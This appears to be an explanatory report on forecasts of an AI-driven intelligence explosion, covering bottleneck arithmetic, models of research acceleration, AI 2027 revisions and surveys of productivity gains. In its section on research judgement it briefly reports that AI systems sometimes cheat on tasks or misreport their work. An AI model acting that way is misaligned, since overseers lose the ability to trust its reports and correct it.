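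In mathematics and programming, companies have begun to replace human examples with post-training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Nobody has to write the answers, so the amount of training material can grow with the number of tasks and the available compute. This method also lets a model become better than the people who would otherwise write its examples, because a program can confirm that an answer is right even if no person could have found it.

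AI research suits this method well. An AI system can change a training program, use it to train a small model and measure within hours whether the model learned more for the same compute. It can run many such tests at once, and the results provide much of the data that AI systems need to get better at AI research.

Biology is harder because researchers testing a drug have to grow cells, treat animals or recruit patients, then wait for an effect that varies from one subject to the next. Chan and colleagues expect progress in such fields to depend more on feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive. They think the main question about data is how widely training on checkable tasks will work.

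A shortage of data therefore seems unlikely to stop AI systems from improving at the parts of AI research where results can be checked. It is more likely to limit their other abilities.

### An acceleration confined to narrow skills

Cunningham and colleagues represent this possibility by dividing AI capabilities into narrow ones, which help AI find better algorithms, and broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities are part of the feedback loop, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while broad capabilities improved more and more slowly.

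Accelerating AI research speeds up the growth of broad capabilities only if the benefit of each doubling in algorithmic efficiency shrinks more slowly than the time it takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that three successive doublings take 4, 3 and 2.25 months and add 8, 4 and 2 points to a model's score on a test of general usefulness. The score rises by 2 points a month during the first doubling, 1.3 during the second and 0.9 during the third, so general usefulness grows more slowly even though AI research is accelerating. If the doublings had instead added 8, 7.2 and 6.5 points, the score would have risen by 2, 2.4 and 2.9 points a month, and broad capabilities would have accelerated too.

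They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would probably extend beyond AI research to other work with quick, reliable checks, such as mathematics, games and much of programming. AI might solve long-standing mathematical problems while messier fields hardly changed. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that AI could become superhuman at computer security and mathematics long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time to adapt.

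This would still be an intelligence explosion in those fields, and it might spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might, while improving its test scores, discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, for instance. Biology would then need much less data, and progress could quickly accelerate across many fields.

### If a tenth of the work can't speed up

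Even within AI research, some tasks may be much harder to automate than others. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up everything except 10 days of work that only people can do. If the other 90 days of work go ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If they go a hundred times as fast, it takes 10.9 days. Even if they took no time at all, the project would still take 10 days, so it can go at most ten times as fast, the same limit as in Thorstad's example of a bottleneck.

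If people had to do half the work, research could go at most twice as fast. An intelligence explosion in the wider sense could still happen under this limit, but research could not speed up beyond it.

Cunningham and colleagues show how similar arithmetic could produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. They suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes and that AI helps to improve only one of them. The compute costs of the two processes add up:

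1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here, A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. For example, a model that learns from its own attempts needs compute both to produce the attempts and to learn from them. Efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed, so 1/A is the total compute for both processes. In the table, A₁ stays at 10, while AI repeatedly doubles A₂.

| A₂ | Cost of the first process | Cost of the second process | Overall efficiency (A) | Gain from the last doubling |
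|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | – |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.86 | 71% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 4.44 | 56% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 6.15 | 38% |
| 32 | 0.1 | 0.031 | 7.62 | 24% |
| 64 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 8.65 | 14% |

At first, the second process accounts for over 90% of the cost, so doubling its efficiency nearly doubles overall efficiency. By the end, the first process accounts for most of the cost, so further doublings achieve little. Overall efficiency can never exceed 10 unless AI also improves the first process. Someone who saw only the first three or four rows might think a self-sustaining acceleration had begun.

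A spurt can also end because the part AI improves is close to its limit. If a program already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, rewriting it can at most double its speed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that sorts AI improvements into types, describes this kind of work as endless, because the hardware and models keep changing, but always subject to a ceiling.

AI currently seems strongest at this kind of work. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's models rewrite a small training program to make it run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. However, the test has a fixed goal and an exact score, so it provides little evidence about the parts of research that have neither.

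### When the human share keeps shrinking

The tenfold limit holds only while people still do a tenth of the work. If AI automated half of the remaining human work every year, the limit would rise from 10 to 20, then 40, then 80. Progress could keep speeding up even though some tasks always remained for people.

According to Chan and colleagues, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, shows that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. The paper gives conditions for an explosion in the strict sense, where quantities such as automated research labour and economic output become infinite in a finite time.

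Several feedback loops together can sustain an acceleration that none of them could sustain alone. Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework, which a simplified example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a 1% improvement in software increases the flow of new software improvements by 0.6%, which is too little to sustain an acceleration, and the same is true of hardware. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in either one increases the flow of improvements in the other by 0.5%. When both improve by 1%, each flow increases by 1.1%, so both accelerate.

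This supports a software-driven explosion less strongly than a wider one, because software alone might stay below the threshold. Chan and colleagues also stress that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back progress.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks how quickly the human share would have to shrink if the numbers of people and chips stayed fixed. He separates two kinds of progress that the usual formula combines. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Doing an already automated task better therefore counts as efficiency rather than capability.

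He makes the distinction because the usual formula implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, extra copies of an AI system don't help with tasks it can't do.

The tasks that only people can do set a ceiling on the speed of research:

Ceiling = (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

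Here, h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. In the strictest case, σ is zero, and extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. The ceiling is then 1/h, so research can go at most ten times as fast when people still do 10% of the tasks. For the same 10%, the ceiling is 100 if σ is 0.5 and about 370 at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61.

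Research gets close to this ceiling only if there is enough AI labour. The next table uses his formula, with σ at 0.61, to show how much faster research goes than with people alone, depending on the share of tasks AI can do and how much labour it supplies compared with the human researchers.

| Tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
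| 50% | 4.3 times | 5.5 times | 5.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 11 times | 68 times | 207 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 11 times | 101 times | 959 times | About 134,000 times |

Large gains require both more AI labour and more automation. In the top row, a hundred times as much AI labour raises the pace only from 4.3 to 5.8, because people are the bottleneck. In the first column, automating 99% of the tasks instead of 90% makes no noticeable difference, because the company has too little AI labour to spread over the extra tasks.

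Tadepalli proves that self-sustaining acceleration has the same requirement. Each time total research effort to date doubles, both efficiency and the ceiling have to more than double, so whichever grows more slowly determines whether progress accelerates. Most earlier analyses of r start from full automation, but in his model AI never takes over every task. Acceleration depends on how quickly the share of tasks left to humans falls, which people could measure now.

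### Which one is more likely to fall short

Tadepalli then estimates both rates from recent data. For efficiency, he combines four estimates. The most relevant one tracks how much compute open models need at run time to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. His central estimate is that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. The staff of leading AI companies, his measure of research effort, grew about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency therefore doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, only just above the threshold of 1.

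He measures capability with METR's time horizon, which doubled about every 131 days after 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to extra compute. Based on how long people need to complete METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people had to do half of all research, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and the next to 8%. With these estimates, the ceiling doubles about 3.45 times for each doubling of research effort, well above the threshold. Even with σ at zero, it would double about 1.35 times.

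Both estimates are very uncertain, and the 95% range for each extends below 1. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. When the cases are ranked by efficiency growth, 85% of the fastest fifth led to an explosion and none of the slowest fifth did.

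That result is surprising if hard-to-automate tasks are seen as the main obstacle, but it depends on a questionable assumption. Tadepalli measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it, and assumes that AI with a given time horizon can do every task shorter than that and none that are longer. But AI might remain bad at a few short tasks, such as choosing the right question for a year's work, which an experienced researcher might do in an afternoon. If so, the human share would stop falling no matter how long AI's time horizon became. METR's 96 tasks are also limited to work that people can set, time and score, so they may leave out much of the work that is hardest to automate.

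The model also omits compute for experiments, and including it would make an explosion harder. But the model counts judgement better than that of the best people only as extra efficiency, which makes an explosion look harder than it would be. Tadepalli acknowledges both omissions and describes his work as an account of what AI labour could contribute.

### Can AI learn research judgement?

Judgement, which researchers often call taste, is the usual example of a task that might resist automation. It includes deciding which problems matter, which results to believe and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic acknowledges that its models still have large gaps in their ability to choose goals, but it has published evidence that they are improving at smaller decisions.

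The company's staff reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude, its AI model, on open-ended problems. They found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn before getting back on track. They showed various models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The model's step was judged better 51% of the time for the best model from November 2025 and 64% for the best from April 2026.

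The 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had turned out badly. Even a mediocre adviser might often have done better. The judge was also a Claude model and may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. The improvement across models is better evidence, because they all faced the same decisions. But with only 129 cases, each percentage could be off by eight or nine points in either direction.

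Whole projects are a harder test. In one, Anthropic gave a group of AI agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers had worked on it for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not work as well on full-scale models.

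Chan and colleagues give another example, in which an automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. They note that workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

Other results are less encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. But they also cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), which describes four attempts at autonomous research and finds weaknesses in both taste and execution. Ideas that reviewers rate highly may still fail when someone tries them. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6, one of the strongest models available, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve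 in hours or days. They also say that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport their work.

The successes have mostly come on tasks where people had already defined success. Anthropic's safety problem had a score, and the next-step decisions were made within projects that people had chosen. It may take months to learn whether a research programme was a good choice, and there are far fewer examples to learn from. Judgement is therefore a data problem too, although a company running thousands of AI research projects could collect examples much faster than any human researcher.

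Anthropic argues that AI could speed up progress greatly without good taste, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If setting the direction took 5% of the work and AI did the rest, research could go 20 times as fast with enough compute, or faster if plentiful AI work partly made up for scarce human judgement. That would be more than enough for an intelligence explosion in the wider sense. Anthropic calls the result "compounding acceleration", but that doesn't follow. If people's share stayed at 5%, the maximum speedup would stop rising while new ideas kept getting harder to find, so progress would eventually slow down.

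## How fast and how far could progress go?

If AI took over the last of the human work, the size of the explosion would depend on the initial speed-up in research, whether research then kept accelerating, and how much further software could improve. Davidson and Houlden estimated a range for each of these and ran a simulation many times with values drawn from the ranges. They measure progress in years at the recent pace, which includes gains from more compute.

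| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a radically different way of building AI. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

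The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. It assumes that the company's compute then stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from more compute. With compute fixed, all progress has to come from software, so three years of AI progress takes six years' worth of software progress.

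### The initial jump

All these researchers would share the same chips for experiments, so research would go less than 900 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden collected several guesses at how much faster it would go. Five AI researchers gave overall estimates that imply software progress about 10 times as fast. When the same five estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied 28 times. Other researchers said they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies 21 times under some further assumptions.

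In a simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast. Having them also think 30 times as fast speeds it up by another factor of 5.5, which makes progress about 15 times as fast overall.

Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They went lower than most of the estimates because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements. The CES formula gives a similar spread, from less than 4 to 30, for values of ρ between −0.5 and 0.

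### Whether progress keeps speeding up

After the jump, progress accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which implies about a 60% chance of acceleration. They reached the median by starting from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjusting it step by step.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
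|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training produces better researchers, not just more of them | 2.8 |
| Post-training and scaffolds improve too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for algorithms that suit ever larger stocks of chips | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software advances, up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment doubles r, and it is hard to check. It rests on the assumption that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to having four times as many AI researchers, which is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Chan and colleagues assume it is equivalent to only twice as many. With their assumption and the other steps unchanged, the median r would be about 0.6, and progress would slow after the initial jump. In a separate check, Davidson and Houlden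 ignore gains in ability and count only reductions in the compute needed to run models. They get an r of 1 to 2, but this leaves out the three downward adjustments at the bottom of the table.

They also assume that r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at software's limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit. If the limit is eleven powers of ten away, which is their median estimate, progress stops accelerating after roughly a 70-fold gain in efficiency. Progress would still be much faster than today, but it would be slowing.

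### The limits of software

Software improvements must have a limit, because no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away that limit is by comparing AI training with human learning. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning. They assume that training the first AI system able to automate AI research takes about 10^28, or 10,000 times as many. Both figures are uncertain, so they allow for a gap of 100-fold to a million-fold.

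They then ask how much better than human learning the best possible learning could be.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Assumed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
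| Combining the best features of different human brains | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures together gives about 7,000, and multiplying the high ones gives about 90 trillion. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to 10 billion, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning puts the limit 6 to 16 powers of ten away. Effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the limit is 6 to 16 years of AI progress away at that rate.

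The largest item in the table comes from a rule of thumb for language models, that a network should learn from about 20 pieces of data for each of its adjustable numbers. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so by this rule it would need 2,000 trillion pieces of data. Davidson and Houlden assume it receives one per second for 30 years, or about a billion. But a second of sight and hearing contains far more information than a fragment of text, and nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains.

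The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's learning algorithm before any individual began learning. The human genome holds only about a billion bits, so the algorithm must be fairly compact. But it could still be hard for researchers to find, and it might not run well on today's chips.

There is little historical evidence for such large gains. Davidson and Houlden know of no case in which training efficiency improved much more than the 100-fold gain that Epoch AI found over three years for GPT-2. They call how far away the limit is a massive remaining uncertainty and admit that their estimate involved guesswork.

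### Which assumptions matter most

The 60% chance of three years in one depends mostly on the initial jump. If the pace of software progress immediately rose at least sixfold and then stayed constant, six years of software progress would fit into one year. Davidson and Houlden spread their estimate of the jump evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, which gives a jump that large about a 60% chance and matches the result of their full simulation. Their best-known figure therefore comes largely from a few researchers' guesses about the effect of abundant labour.

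Acceleration after the jump matters more for short bursts. If the pace stayed constant after the jump, fitting three years of progress into four months would take an 18-fold jump, which has only about a 21% chance. The full simulation, which includes acceleration, puts the chance of that much progress in four months at about 40%.

The chance of ten years of progress in one is also more sensitive to r and to the limits of software. In another version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over. This version starts earlier, so Davidson and Houlden raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limits three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of three years of progress in one rose only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of ten rose from 17% to 32%. Allowing for retraining time changed both figures by at most two percentage points.

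Davidson and Houlden place the limits at most 16 years of progress away, so the main simulation can't produce 30 years.

They also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, so a shortage of compute never caps the pace. A lower elasticity would make the larger results less likely. But a real company would probably keep adding chips, which would increase progress.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a faster explosion, in which AI becomes superhuman at coding, then at AI research and then at nearly everything, all within months in 2027. They later explained that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's median forecast.

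The two forecasts also use different methods. *AI 2027* relies less on estimates of r and more on estimates of how long people would need to build superhuman AI without help from AI. For example, if people needed ten years for one step and AI made research 20 times as fast, the step would take six months. This method avoids estimating diminishing returns directly, but it requires guessing how long people would take to do something they have never done.

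The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, has since built a more detailed simulation called the AI Futures Model, which uses a series of milestones. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The later milestones are AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence.

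Even these forecasters considered a takeoff of a few months only one of many possibilities, and their model's estimates of the time between these milestones have been changing. In August 2026, they added the training of new models to their simulation, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of them, Brendan Halstead, also adjusted the time from automated coder to expert-level AI by hand. He set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations, in case unknown steps had to happen one after another. He set a maximum of two, five or ten years in three-quarters of them, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

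The date of the first milestone is equally uncertain. In one simple version of the forecast, the speed-up AI gives programmers, minus 1, grows exponentially. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to spring 2028. If doubling took 3.5 months instead, the date would move to late 2027.

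AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot within a year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group judged that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario, and Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down.

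The November revision followed a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. They published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions. Much of the change depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

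The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people had tried to slow AI down.

### A second jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6

A superhuman AI researcher isn't necessarily a superintelligence, and the system it builds may not be one either. One way to judge how far an intelligence explosion might go is to convert efficiency gains into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

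The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, and it puts the index's current growth at 15 points a year. If effective compute is growing tenfold a year, each tenfold increase adds about 15 points, and each doubling adds about 4.5.

In the 17-month example, efficiency doubles nine times, which would add about 41 points. Epoch AI gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, a score of 167. The gain between those two models took three and a half years and enormous growth in compute, whereas the example produces a gain of about the same size in 17 months with no new chips.

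That gain was large in practice. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists recent achievements of frontier AI, including moving a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. GPT-4 could not do this. If AI already matched human researchers, another gain of the same size would probably take it well past them, at least in fields where a computer can check the results.

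The index can't show whether that would be superintelligence, because its points have no fixed meaning outside the tests. AI gained 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, but the next 41 might add much more or much less useful ability than the last 41 did. Tests also stop distinguishing between models that answer nearly every question correctly, and harder questions are difficult to write when few people can check the answers.

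The conversion between effective compute and ECI may also fail. The AI Futures Project assumed a straight-line relationship between ECI and the logarithm of effective compute, then fitted it to the current score and growth rate. It warns that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Most of the data come from years when algorithms and compute grew together, whereas the example holds compute fixed. Genewein and colleagues regard such indexes as a sound basis for extrapolation, but they note that simple scaling trends sometimes break down and that gains eventually level off.

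### More thought or better thought

An explosion could bring more AI researchers, faster ones or more intelligent ones. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a virtual world. If everything in that world sped up equally, its inhabitants might notice nothing, while people outside would soon be unable to follow events there. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion would have occurred if neither group experienced one.

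Speed alone could matter a great deal in practice. A researcher who thinks 120 times as fast does a year's thinking in three days. But thinking faster about a bad idea only leads to the wrong conclusion sooner, and even a fast researcher has to wait for experiments.

Davidson and Houlden expect a mixture of all three kinds of gain. They cite a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of the effect of a million-fold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress. A company that had 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, would then have 30 million thinking 120 times as fast. Each would also surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between the best expert and a typical one.

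Genewein and colleagues would call a system superintelligent only if, in virtually every field, it reliably outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It would have to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Fifty thousand experts would do 500,000 years of work in ten years, while Greenblatt's starting group of 30,000 systems would do 900,000 years of thinking in one year.

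On quantity of thought alone, a company could therefore come close to the standard in AI research before any explosion began. The comparison ignores how hard it is to divide up the work and how long experiments take, and it covers only one field. Genewein and colleagues themselves think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of fast human-level systems amounted to superintelligence, even if no single system surpassed a person.

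### Beyond the human level

Theory offers little reason to expect intelligence to stop near the human level. Hutter, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, developed a mathematical description of an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, updates those weights as it observes the world, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can do better on average across all those environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers have designed approximations that improve with more computing power.

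This sets an upper limit but doesn't show how quickly AI could approach it. Simple versions of these approximations need rapidly growing amounts of compute for each equal gain in intelligence, so they could improve forever and still be useless in practice.

Even a superintelligence would have to obey physical and mathematical limits. Genewein and colleagues point out that signals can't travel faster than light, that some problems take too much computation for any machine, and that growing an organism or building a factory takes time. Hutter also expects the laws of physics to prevent infinite progress, but he notes that today's computers are so far from those limits that reaching them would still transform the world.

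Two other obstacles could arise much sooner. One is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, the possibility that AI trained on human writing can only recombine human concepts. They doubt that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If AI had to discover new concepts through physical experiments, progress might be no faster than those experiments.

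The other obstacle is evaluation, because a company can improve a system only if it can tell which version is better. That gets harder once people can no longer judge the system's work. AI could help judge answers that can't be checked automatically, but the company would then need some way to know that the AI's judgments were right.

An AI system might also be extremely intelligent without being ready for most important jobs. Ord compares it to an exceptionally bright new graduate, who could succeed at almost anything but has never run a company or reported a difficult news story. He thinks gaining that experience could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This would delay the economic effects of an intelligence explosion more than the explosion itself.

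### Forecasts of acceleration

Forecasters disagree widely, partly because they are answering different questions. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, experts put the chance of a sharp acceleration at 20%, and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, put it at 8%. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Clark's estimates don't measure speed, because a fully automated process could still make slow progress.

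Forecasts became much more dramatic in November 2026. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, said that much faster gains in AI capabilities were likely within a year or two, as AI began to automate AI research. This fits the smooth but fast takeoff he expected in 2018. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" matters because extending a trend assumes that no new bottleneck appears. The article also reports that even among the people most worried about AI risks, the consensus is that extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

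Ord considers an intelligence explosion credible but unlikely. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he said that AI might take over coding without learning to choose the right experiments or invent new designs. Even if it learned to do both, progress might level off as research got harder. His median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world and at least double the pace of science was 2038, and his 80% range ran from about three years to more than a century away. He said he couldn't rule out it arriving within nine months. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace four months after the interview, so Ord's figures don't reflect it.

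## Is AI already speeding up its own development enough?

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. That doesn't show that the pace will keep rising, as it would in a self-sustaining acceleration, because AI could double the speed of research once and then add little more.

Cunningham and colleagues test whether such an acceleration has already begun. Their threshold is 15% more research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and their estimate is 9%.

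### The three terms of the test

The test multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates if the result is above 1:

returns to research effort × response of research effort to ability × response of ability to efficiency > 1

The first term, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, based on a 2024 estimate for the main stage of training. They assume research effort also triples, because the staff of frontier companies and the world's stock of AI chips have both grown at roughly that rate. These assumptions make r about 1.

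The estimate of how much ability rises with algorithmic efficiency comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. The formula expresses this as 6.5 points each time efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).

Nobody has measured the remaining term, how much one more ECI point adds to research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, which gives the 15% threshold. Put another way, when r is 1, a doubling of efficiency has to double research effort just to keep progress steady. The doubling adds 4.5 ECI points, and if each point raises research effort by about 15%, compounded, effort roughly doubles.

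They use Anthropic to estimate the actual response roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers said AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48%. Meeting the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly 12-fold gain.

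### One input can reverse the result

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. The table applies the test to four estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research effort still tripling every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Threshold per ECI point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Main training stage, frontier models | 0.8 | 18% | 19 times |
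| 3 times | Main training stage | 1.0 | 15% | 12 times |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.1 | 13% | 9 times |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2 times |

The bottom row uses Anson Ho's 2026 estimate for Epoch AI, which gives a threshold of about 7%. This is below the 9% estimate, so by this calculation self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun.

But the bottom row combines a recent estimate of progress with older growth rates for staff and chips. The share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding inference rose 100-fold within six months, so research effort has probably grown faster since coding agents arrived. If this inference made up only 5% of research spending and kept growing at that rate for a year, research effort would grow about 4.5-fold instead of threefold, and the threshold would go back up to about 10%.

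In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Why 9% is probably too high

The fourfold gain comes from a poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases in their answers.

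People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a randomized trial, published by METR in 2025, in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. That result is out of date because the tools were much weaker then, but METR's research has also shown that developers can overestimate their gains. METR (2026) criticized the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

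In METR's own survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over 16 points, that would be 2% to 4% a point. The two surveys covered different people, and Anthropic's researchers may well get more out of AI than most technical workers do, but the gap between the results is large.

Even if researchers did work four times as fast, research as a whole would speed up less, because it also needs compute for experiments. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a frontier model. If labour is given that weight and has an elasticity of substitution of 1 with compute, a fourfold gain in labour makes research only about 1.6 times as productive, or 3% a point.

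The poll also combines the effect of better models with the effect of using them more. Companies now give their researchers far more inference compute than they did in early 2025. The test is whether progress would accelerate with compute fixed, so the benefit of running more agents shouldn't count towards the 9%.

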